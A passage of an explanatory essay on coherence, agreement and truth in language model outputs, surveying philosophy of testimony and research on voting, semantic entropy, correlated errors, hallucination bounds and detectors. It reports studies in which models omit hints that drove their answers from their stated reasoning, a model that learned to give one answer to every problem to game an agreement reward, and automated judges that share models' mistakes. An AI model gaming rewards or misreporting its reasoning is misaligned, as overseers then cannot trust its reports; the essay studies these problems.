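Luc Bovens and Olsson gave a more thorough reply, which was that Klein and Warfield compared the probabilities of the stories without the evidence that led the detective to each belief. Including that evidence can make the longer story the more probable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl that it can't fly, and Rick that it is a penguin.

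Suppose that Tweety is at first thought to be a flying bird with probability 0.49, a penguin with probability 0.01 and a flightless animal that isn't a bird with probability 0.50. Jane then says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. Each is five times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false. Both reports can be true only if Tweety is a penguin, which now has a probability of about 0.05, so it is much more likely that one of them is mistaken. Now suppose Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. People rarely say "penguin" by accident, so if he is a hundred times as likely to say it when it's true as when it's false, the probability that all three reports are true is about 0.83.

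This reply works only if Rick is a separate source. When a model writes that Tweety is a bird that can't fly, then adds that Tweety is a penguin so that the story makes sense, the addition is not a third report from a separate source. It makes the text more coherent but is poor evidence for the earlier claims. Klein and Warfield's objection therefore has more force against a single generated answer than against the detective, who went out and found evidence of the twin.

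Even with independent and credible sources, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this without deciding how to measure coherence. They consider sources that are independent and equally reliable. They define reliability as *r* = 1 − *x*, where *x* is the probability that a source makes its report if the report is false, divided by the probability that it makes the report if it is true. A worthless source has *r* = 0 and a perfect one *r* = 1. If *a*ᵢ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of *n* claims are false, the probability that all of them are true after the reports is

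*a*₀ / [*a*₀ + *a*₁(1 − *r*) + *a*₂(1 − *r*)² + … + *a*ₙ(1 − *r*)ⁿ].

Their example has two sets of three claims each:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true, before any reports | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All three true, after reports with *r* = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All three true, after reports with *r* = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

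Very reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is that exactly one report is false. This is more likely in set A, so set B is more likely to be true. With less reliable sources, two mistakes become a serious possibility, and set A is more likely to be true because set B has a 0.70 probability of exactly two false claims. But a set's coherence depends on its claims, not on who reports them, so the same set must be at least as coherent as the other at both levels of reliability. Whichever set we pick as the more coherent, it is less likely to be true at one of those levels.

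Bovens and Hartmann prove that four assumptions about coherence can't all be true. The assumptions are that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, that it applies to sets of several claims, that any two sets can be ranked by it, and that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the ranking assumption is false, since it may make no sense to ask which of two very different stories is more coherent.

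Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable or guesses, and nobody knows which. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* is now the probability that a witness is reliable, the claim's probability after both reports is

[*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)]² / [*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*)].

With *h* = 0.1 and *r* = 1/3, this gives the 0.8 of the ten-answer example.

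Two witnesses might both name Steve, one of ten equally likely suspects, or both say only that the culprit is one of a certain five. If each witness has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, the claim about Steve has a probability of 0.93 after their testimony and the vaguer claim 0.90. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.60. So a measure that rates agreement on Steve as more coherent gives the higher score to the less probable claim when the witnesses are less reliable, and one that rates the vaguer agreement as more coherent does so when they are more reliable. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure, which divides the probability that the claims are all true by the product of their separate probabilities, gives 10 for the pair that names Steve and 2 for the other. A measure that gives both pairs the same value avoids Olsson's argument only because it can't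 distinguish them.

Olsson allows the prior probability of the claim to vary between the cases, which critics regard as unfair. Bovens and Hartmann's example avoids this objection because the prior probability that all three claims are true is 0.05 in both sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding still more things equal may make coherence a sign of truth by definition. The entry also describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. Coherence can therefore be a useful but fallible guide to truth.

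The impossibility results concern degrees of coherence, so they count against ranking generated answers by a coherence score, even one that measures coherence perfectly. They don't refute Lewis's basic point that a second independent and credible report makes the first more likely to be true.

### Asking one model many times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google turned this into a method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model works through a problem step by step many times, say 40, with different random choices each time. A program then ignores the working, counts the final answers and returns the most common one. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from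 about 57 to 74 per cent.

Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts at a calculation works because different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over nine other answers, 40 attempts will produce the right answer about 16 times and each wrong one about three times. The most common answer will therefore almost always be right, even though most attempts are wrong.

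The same reasoning fails if the errors cluster on one answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. A vote over 100 tries is then right only about one time in seven, and a vote over 1,000 tries almost never. More samples only identify the model's most common answer more reliably.

Unlike the reports of Lewis's witnesses, repeated samples are not independent. They all come from the same trained model, so a mistake in the training text can affect every one of them. Similarly, if a kitchen thermometer reads five degrees too high, the average of a hundred readings will be very steady but still five degrees too high. Magnus's doubts about asking one chatbot several times are justified for errors of this kind, but asking again helps a lot with random slips in a calculation.

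Semantic entropy uses disagreement as a warning instead of choosing a winner. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Suppose someone asks a model ten times at what temperature water boils at 7,500 feet. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model generates the ten answers, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A second program groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "About 198 °F", "water boils at 198 degrees Fahrenheit there" and "roughly 92 °C" all go in one group.
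3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*.

If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If eight mean 198 °F and two mean 205 °F, it is about 0.72 bits. If all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of the same correct answer would also score about 3.3 bits. The simplest version counts the answers, while another weights them by the probabilities the model assigned to them.

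Farquhar and colleagues tested the method more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They scored each error-detection method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.69. So semantic entropy is useful, but in about a fifth of such comparisons it rates the right answer as more uncertain.

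The method suits errors like the three different wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Even a user who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two of them were wrong. But if a popular website printed a wrong birthday for someone and other sites copied it, a model trained on those sites might give that date every time, and the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and they exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong.

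Later work has shown that consistent errors can also arise from sources other than mistakes in the training data. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Adi Simhi and colleagues looked for questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong when the prompt changed slightly. The model gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy and other measures, so a user who took its certainty as a sign of truth would have accepted them.

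Voting still helps modern models on mathematics. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), Yichao Fu and colleagues report that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved about 92 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition in a single attempt, and 97 per cent when they took the majority answer from 512 attempts. Voting suits these problems because their answers are whole numbers with hundreds of possible values, so independent errors seldom produce the same wrong answer. It is less obvious how to apply voting to longer written answers, such as five paragraphs on tenancy law.

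Agreement can also lose its value as evidence of truth if a model is trained to produce it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts, without using the correct answers. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, presumably because the majority was often right. In longer runs, the model learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which earned it a perfect score for agreement while its accuracy collapsed.

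### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking several models may not produce independent reports, because the models have learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of another. A mistake that is common on the web can easily reach all of them, even if differences in company, design and training run lead them to make different errors elsewhere.

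In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same errors, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a test with four options per question, two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Question-setters include tempting wrong options, so even independent sources would share some errors. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both.

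Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). More accurate models agree more simply because they are more often right, but after correcting for this, Goel and colleagues still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that automated judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and a judge that shares a model's misconception has no basis for marking it as an error.

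In the ten-answer example, suppose the two sources are still each right 40 per cent of the time, but when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time instead of one time in nine. They are still both right with probability 0.16, but they now agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216. The answer they agree on is therefore right with probability 0.16/0.376, or about 0.43. The second report has raised the probability by about three percentage points instead of forty.

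Agreement between two accurate models can make their answer more likely to be true. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, then an answer they share is right about 96 per cent of the time. In practice, though, models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If both are wrong on 15 per cent of questions, instead of the 4 per cent that independence would give, the figure falls to about 89 per cent, which is still a real improvement on 80. A user who sees five models agree may mistakenly count them as five independent sources, when they may be worth little more than one or two.

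Search can increase or reduce the overlap. Two systems that retrieve the same web page are like the source that copies, even if competing companies made them. If one finds a government table and the other finds a physicist's own measurements, their agreement is much closer to what Lewis had in mind. A reader can tell these cases apart by checking where each answer came from, but not by counting the answers that agree.

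Disagreement between models is easier to use than agreement, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however much the models have in common. So a second model is worth consulting even when its agreement would be weak evidence of truth. Like a contradiction within a single text, though, the disagreement doesn't show which answer to reject.

### Facts, values and the web of truth

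Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a model might fill gaps and correct errors in the text it learns from by looking for what fits together. This might work because, in his view, true things are all connected, while lies are "kind of disconnected". Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, asks when this could work. He calls the truths in a domain systematic if they form a coherent whole, so that people can infer some of them from others.

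In a simple example he borrows from Rescher, a three-by-three grid has a single x in the middle row of the left-hand column. Someone has a list of truths about the grid: there is exactly one x, it isn't in the top row, it isn't in the bottom row, it isn't in the right-hand column, and so on. If the statement about the right-hand column goes missing, she can recover it from the others, as long as they include the statement that the x isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. Similarly, if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, whether or not anybody has written that down.

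Systematic truth can also help to correct errors. In another of Queloz's examples, several witnesses collude to deceive a detective. Their stories fit together, but sooner or later the stories will probably conflict with something the detective has established beyond doubt, and then he can reassess everything the witnesses told him. This is a good answer to the fiction objection, as long as the detective has established something. If all he has is two equally coherent stories, he can't use coherence to choose between them. Queloz accepts this and suggests that developers break such ties by giving extra weight to authoritative sources in the training data, though someone would still have to find out which sources deserve it.

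Queloz also distinguishes a coherent output from one that a system reached *by means of* coherence. Training on human ratings encourages coherent answers because raters dislike contradictions, but this doesn't show that the model has compared its claims with everything else it has learned. He thinks current models probably make only limited and indirect use of the wider connections among truths, though he grants that nobody can be sure what they learn in order to predict text well.

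His main argument is that truths about values may be much less systematic than truths about geography. It relies on value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, that they can conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. Suppose a man asks a friend for her opinion of his first novel, which is dreadful. Honesty requires her to say so, and kindness requires her not to. According to pluralists, both of her beliefs about what she ought to do can be true, whereas if a traveller believes that Paris is west of Prague and also that it is east of Prague, one of the beliefs must be false. If the friend tells the man the truth, she may reasonably regret hurting him, which would make no sense if kindness had not really required her to keep quiet.

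If that's right, a model can't rely on consistency in ethics as it can in geography. What it has learned about honesty may not let it infer much about kindness, and a conflict between the two needn't mean it has made a mistake. Queloz points to researchers who extracted moral principles from a model and filtered them for consistency. If moral truths conflict, such filtering removes some of them.

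The methods based on repeated sampling face the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers the question about the novel 100 times, and 60 answers advise honesty while 40 advise tact. A majority vote returns "be honest" and hides the case for tact. The semantic entropy is about 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two groups, so the answers look like guesses. But all 100 may describe both considerations accurately and differ only in which they put first. Queloz describes a system better suited to such questions, called Kaleido, which lists the relevant values separately and scores how far each bears on the situation. He argues that the friend must still decide for herself which value matters more to her in this case, and that the more values conflict, the more such decisions she faces.

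The argument won't persuade people who reject pluralism. Utilitarians hold that a single value, such as the satisfaction of preferences, settles every conflict, and Kantians typically hold that real moral obligations never conflict. On either view, contradictory moral advice is as sure a sign of error as contradictory claims about geography. Queloz could also be clearer about how much inconsistency pluralism allows. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against it" are consistent, so even a pluralist can expect a system not to contradict itself about what honesty requires. If a model advises Anna to tell her friend the truth and advises Ben to lie, and their situations are otherwise the same, it needs to identify some difference between them. Giving it the same story with the names exchanged is an easy way to test whether it can.

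## Can errors be recognised without checking anything outside the system?

Comparing a model's answers with one another can expose some errors without an outside check, but no method of this kind can expose them all.

Suppose nobody ever wrote down Marta's birthday. Imagine two possible worlds that contain exactly the same texts, but she was born on 7 March in one and 8 March in the other. In both worlds, a language model writes that she was born on 7 March. A judge who sees only text has the same evidence in both, and so gives the same verdict. Whether that verdict is "true" or "false", it is wrong in one of the worlds. A cleverer judge would have the same problem. Choosing verdicts at random doesn't help either, because a judge who says "true" 70 per cent of the time in one world also does so in the other.

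But a judge who must be wrong in some possible world needn't be wrong often. Ignoring leap years, Marta could have been born on any of 365 dates. A judge who knows that nobody recorded her birthday can reject any date the model gives, and will be wrong only once in 365 cases. The judge can't find out when Marta was born, but can tell that the model is guessing. This works less well for a claim like "Marta was born in the first half of the year", since a guess has about an even chance of being right. A judge can also decline to give a verdict.

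Most claims are also connected to more recorded facts than Marta's birthday is. Two worlds could have the same texts even if water boiled at a lower temperature on a mountain in only one of them, but then many cooks and physicists in one world must have misread their thermometers. A judge who sees only text can't rule this out, but has excellent reason to reject the false pasta note. The judge relies on outside checks that other people made and wrote down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observations, from systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. The argument about Marta is strongest for arbitrary facts that nobody recorded.

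Some errors can be recognised without any information about the world. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate attempts, although the spelling alone shows that there is one. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. So a model can sometimes correct such an error by working more carefully. But some answers that follow from the text alone, such as the content of a well-encrypted message, would take far too long to compute.

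### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues' theory connects how hard it is to recognise false statements with how often a model writes them. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from *E*.

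Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the accepted statements occur in the source of the training text and how often the model generates them.

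In the proof, 2 × err_iiv is the share of valid statements that the model rejects plus the share of false ones that it accepts, because the test is half valid and half false. If the model accepts a tenth of the false statements, it must generate those statements at least a tenth of the time, since each has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it rejects a fifth of the valid test statements, it must generate rejected statements a fifth of the time, to within δ. Few of these can be valid, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The valid ones add up to at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest are false.

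For example, suppose a model's training data omits the birthdays of *n* people, and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each person. There are *n* true statements and 364*n* false ones. Each has a probability of 1/(365*n*), just below the threshold of 1/(364*n*), so the model rejects every statement and gets half the test wrong. With δ = 0, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

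A model can avoid the bound by always writing "I don't know", but then δ is large, because the training text rarely says only that. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after ordinary training to predict text. If it weren't, the model could improve its predictions by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together. They describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual rate of correctness. Their bound therefore applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Later training can make δ large. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" needn't make any errors.

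The inequality also implies that if a calibrated model rarely writes falsehoods, its probabilities separate valid statements from random errors fairly well. But readers need to detect the errors that models write, which are not a random selection. A popular misconception may have a high probability, in which case the test accepts it. So a model could do very well on Is-It-Valid and still be poor at detecting its own mistakes.

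### Facts that occur once

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often a model will invent arbitrary facts. If one example is removed at random from a large set of training examples, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is the share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once. A new question from the same source is about like the removed example, so this share estimates how often the model will be asked about a fact that was not in its training data. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

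Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used it to set a lower limit on invented facts. The 2025 version also covers questions and "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Let sr be the share of the *N* training examples whose question occurs only once, not counting those answered "I don't know". If every question has at least *m* wrong answers, then with 99 per cent probability

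err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The correction terms in the formula lower that figure, especially for smaller collections. With δ = 0 and 364 wrong dates per person, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples and 8 per cent for a million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee any errors.

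*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the rate of invented facts rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once in training. Miao and Kearns also gave extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the total, which made the model less well calibrated but in some cases halved the rate of invented facts. Better calibration in this technical sense can therefore leave the reader with more invented facts.

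The bound has several unrealistic assumptions. Real training text contains errors and can state the same fact in many wordings, though Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. Real facts are also seldom completely independent. A birthday is close to the ideal case, but a country's capital appears in thousands of texts, and models rarely get it wrong. *Innovation* (2026) criticises the original bound of Kalai and Vempala, which becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one also makes an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts. The 2025 formula avoids this weakness because its corrections shrink as the training text grows, but only by assuming from the start that answers are random and independent.

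*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds to a different pessimistic result, that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can have a tiny total probability if people rarely type them, and the paper proves that enough good training data can make the overall probability of error very small. This is compatible with the bound on facts seen once, because more data can turn rare facts into common ones, although it can't supply Marta's birthday if nobody wrote it down.

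### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Even if a model can't find the right answer, it could still recognise that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that current scoring discourages it from saying so, because a wrong answer loses no more points than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model is 80 per cent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it is 60 per cent sure, its expected score is −0.6, so it should say "I don't know".

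*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the method, a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and says "I don't know" if they aren't. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved scores at every penalty. With no penalty, the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

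This is fairly good evidence that models can recognise some of their own errors without outside information. The models were still badly overconfident. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the extra step, even though each question included the rule. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher. The researchers could detect this overconfidence only because they had the correct answers.

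### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a detector trained only on true statements could learn to recognise false ones, even with unlimited time and computing power. They describe each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given the possible worlds but not told which one is actual. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each step it must output a verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if from some point on its verdict is always right.

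A lighthouse example illustrates the difficulty. The lamp either works every night forever or fails permanently after some night, which could be the first, the hundredth or any other. A language model generates the claim that the lamp was lit every night. The detector receives only true statements of the form "The lamp was lit on night 12", and never a statement that the lamp was dark.

Suppose someone orders the statements to make detection difficult. She repeats "The lamp was lit on night 1" until the detector flags the model as making errors. It must eventually do so, because the lamp may have failed after that night. She then adds night 2 and repeats both statements until the detector flags the model again, and so on forever. Every night eventually appears, so the lamp never failed and the model was right, but the detector has flagged it infinitely many times. A detector that flagged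 the model less readily would miss the model's errors in one of the worlds where the lamp broke.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the actual world from its true statements. The learning theorist Dana Angluin had already worked out when a learner can do this, and for most collections of worlds it is impossible. It is possible for some, including one that Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly offer as an example of the difficulty, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. That number is itself one of the multiples, so a learner who always guesses the smallest number seen so far will eventually be right.

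The result changes if the detector also receives false statements marked as false, such as "The lamp was lit on night 101", because it can then check whether the model would produce them. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every collection of worlds they consider, provided that every statement eventually appears with a correct label. They take this as support for training on human feedback.

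The proof offers less support than it seems to, because the detector catches an error only after someone has labelled a falsehood that the model produces, and those labels serve as an outside check. Training a detector is worthwhile only if it can learn from some labelled errors to recognise others, and the proof doesn't cover whether it can. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can cope with mistaken labels. The negative result is also limited, since it concerns the model's whole output rather than a single claim and requires a verdict that is eventually always right. A detector that caught 95 per cent of errors would still be very useful, even though it would fail this standard.

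### Does the displayed reasoning help?

Many models write out steps before their final answer. If those steps showed how the model reached the answer, a reader could look for where it went wrong or started guessing. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model produced the answer, from plausible ones, which convince readers and may even give a valid route to the answer, though not necessarily the one the model took.

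They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board, think, and add one word. She will write down whatever helps her continue, which may leave out most of her thinking. She may also use a private code. For example, a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. The program would work correctly, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would misunderstand what it was computing.

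The analogy shows only that useful steps can be unfaithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning just 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

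Unprompted rationalisation seems to be much rarer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The researchers estimated the rate of such unfaithful pairs at 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These two studies measure different things, so the same model can do badly on one and well on the other. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the newer ones may well have different rates.

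An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. If every step of a calculation is valid, the result is correct however the model found it, and a reader can follow the steps without knowing what happened inside the model. Faithfulness matters more when a step can't be checked from the text alone, such as "I remember this date from her obituary". From a faithful explanation, the reader would learn that the model had guessed Marta's birthday. If the explanation instead mentioned an obituary that doesn't exist, the reader would have to look for it to find out.

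### What internal signals add

Developers can also look at the probability a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If "lower" has a probability of 0.97 after "On a mountain, water boils at a", the model strongly favours that word. If many dates have similar probabilities after "Marta was born on", the date it writes is probably a guess.

A common way to score a whole answer is to take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring lower because of their length. However, this mean can hide a doubtful detail among predictable words. If an answer has twenty tokens, nineteen with a probability of 0.9 and a date with a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.81. With only three other tokens at 0.9, it would be 0.52. Using the least probable token as the score avoids this problem, but it can flag an answer just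 for containing an unusual adjective.

Token probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the claim is to be true, so a misconception that thousands of people have repeated may get a high probability. Training on ratings can also weaken the link between probability and truth. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before that training and less closely afterwards.

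The model's internal activity may contain more information than its output probabilities. Karbasi and colleagues cite a detector by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that classifies statements using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The detector did considerably better than methods based on probabilities. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on sentences that people had marked as true or false.

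Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, proposed to score each token by how typical it would be of a stronger model. They call the model under assessment the student and the stronger one the expert. The method works as follows:

1. Both models answer the same questions. A token in the student's answer counts as correct if the expert has the same token in the same position.
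2. For each sufficiently common token, a program finds the pattern in the student's hidden states that best separates the correct uses from the incorrect ones.
3. When the student answers a new question, the program uses these patterns to estimate the probability that each token agrees with the expert. It no longer needs the expert.
4. The program combines these estimates with ordinary token probabilities and their entropy into 15 measures of the whole answer. A classifier uses the measures to predict whether the answer is correct.

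Ermilova and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, mathematics problems and programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. For BF the expert was a compiler rather than a language model. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers that the classifier identifies, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares a simple classifier that uses all 15 measures with the best single measure based on ordinary token probabilities or entropy:

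| Task and student | Best single ordinary measure | All 15 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedGemma | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| BF programs | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, first set of labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics, second set of labels | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The combination helps in medicine and BF, but not in mathematics. When Ermilova and colleagues trained the mathematics classifiers on one batch of problems and tested them on another, the full set scored 0.52 and 0.50, which is close to guessing. They attribute this to the different proportions of correct answers in the two batches. A real user's questions may also differ from the training questions, so this weakness matters in practice.

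It is also unclear how much the comparison with the expert contributes, because combining several ordinary measures might have helped by itself. Ermilova and colleagues tried small neural networks on every possible subset of the 15 measures, and the best subset always included at least one that uses the expert. But 8 of the measures don't use the expert, so only 255 of the 32,767 possible subsets leave it out, and the best subset could easily include one that uses the expert by chance.

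The definition of a correct token is also rather crude. If the student begins with "Yes," and the expert doesn't, every later token shifts position and may count as wrong, even if the two answers mean the same thing. The method has estimates only for tokens that occur at least 1,000 times in the data, which for MedGemma was 851 of 38,926 distinct tokens. Many of the remaining tokens may be parts of rare names and technical terms, where errors are hard for a reader to notice. A common token can also be typical of the expert and still be false, because large models share many mistakes.

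Ermilova and colleagues designed the method for situations in which nobody has the correct answer. Using the finished classifier doesn't require one, but training and testing it do. For BF, they ran each program and compared its output with the intended output, which is a real outside check. For medicine, a language model labelled the answers.

Two automated judges labelled the same 6,845 mathematics solutions. One compared each solution with an expert's and marked 6,453 as correct. The other worked without the expert's answers and marked only 3,452 as correct. The two must have disagreed on at least 3,001 solutions, or 44 per cent of the total. A classifier that predicts one judge's labels well may therefore be quite bad at predicting the other's, and somebody would have to check the mathematics to find out which labels are closer to the truth.

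## Does an intelligible text give its reader a right to believe it?

Most readers never check a chatbot's answers, but people seldom check what other people tell them either. A woman on a train mentions that she grew up in Spokane, and the man beside her believes her without knowing whether she usually tells the truth. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) uses a conversation like this to introduce a dispute between the eighteenth-century philosophers Thomas Reid and David Hume. Reid thought that people may take one another's word as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Hume thought they first need evidence that the speaker is trustworthy.

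The American philosopher Tyler Burge sided with Reid in a 1993 paper, "Content Preservation". According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept a claim that is intelligible to her and presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. If the principle covers generated text, a reader who knows nothing about boiling at altitude is entitled to believe the false pasta note, since she understands it and nothing in it looks wrong to her. She is not entitled to believe everything in the contradictory note, because the contradiction is a reason for doubt.

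Burge calls this right an entitlement. Someone who trusts a witness because the witness has always been honest has a reason she could state, but an entitlement doesn't require one. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that children are entitled to believe what they see, even though they lack the concepts to argue that their eyes are reliable. Burge treats listening in much the same way. Reid had already pointed out that children could learn nothing from adults if they first had to collect evidence of the adults' honesty.

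*Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) explains that, on Burge's view, hearers are entitled to believe others only if doing so is reliable in normal conditions, though they don't have to show that it is. Roughly, normal conditions are those in which people acquired the ability to understand speech. If the woman on the train is a habitual liar, the man isn't in normal conditions, but he is still entitled to believe her because he has no reason to suspect that she is one.

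### From intelligibility to truth

Burge's argument for the principle has two steps. First, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because a speaker needs beliefs and intentions to express a thought, and can have these only by perceiving, reasoning and acting in the world. Second, a rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being forms mostly true beliefs and corrects its mistakes. An intelligible statement is therefore a fallible sign of truth. Neither step relies on how often people have told the truth in the past, and Burge means the argument to hold for a rational Martian too.

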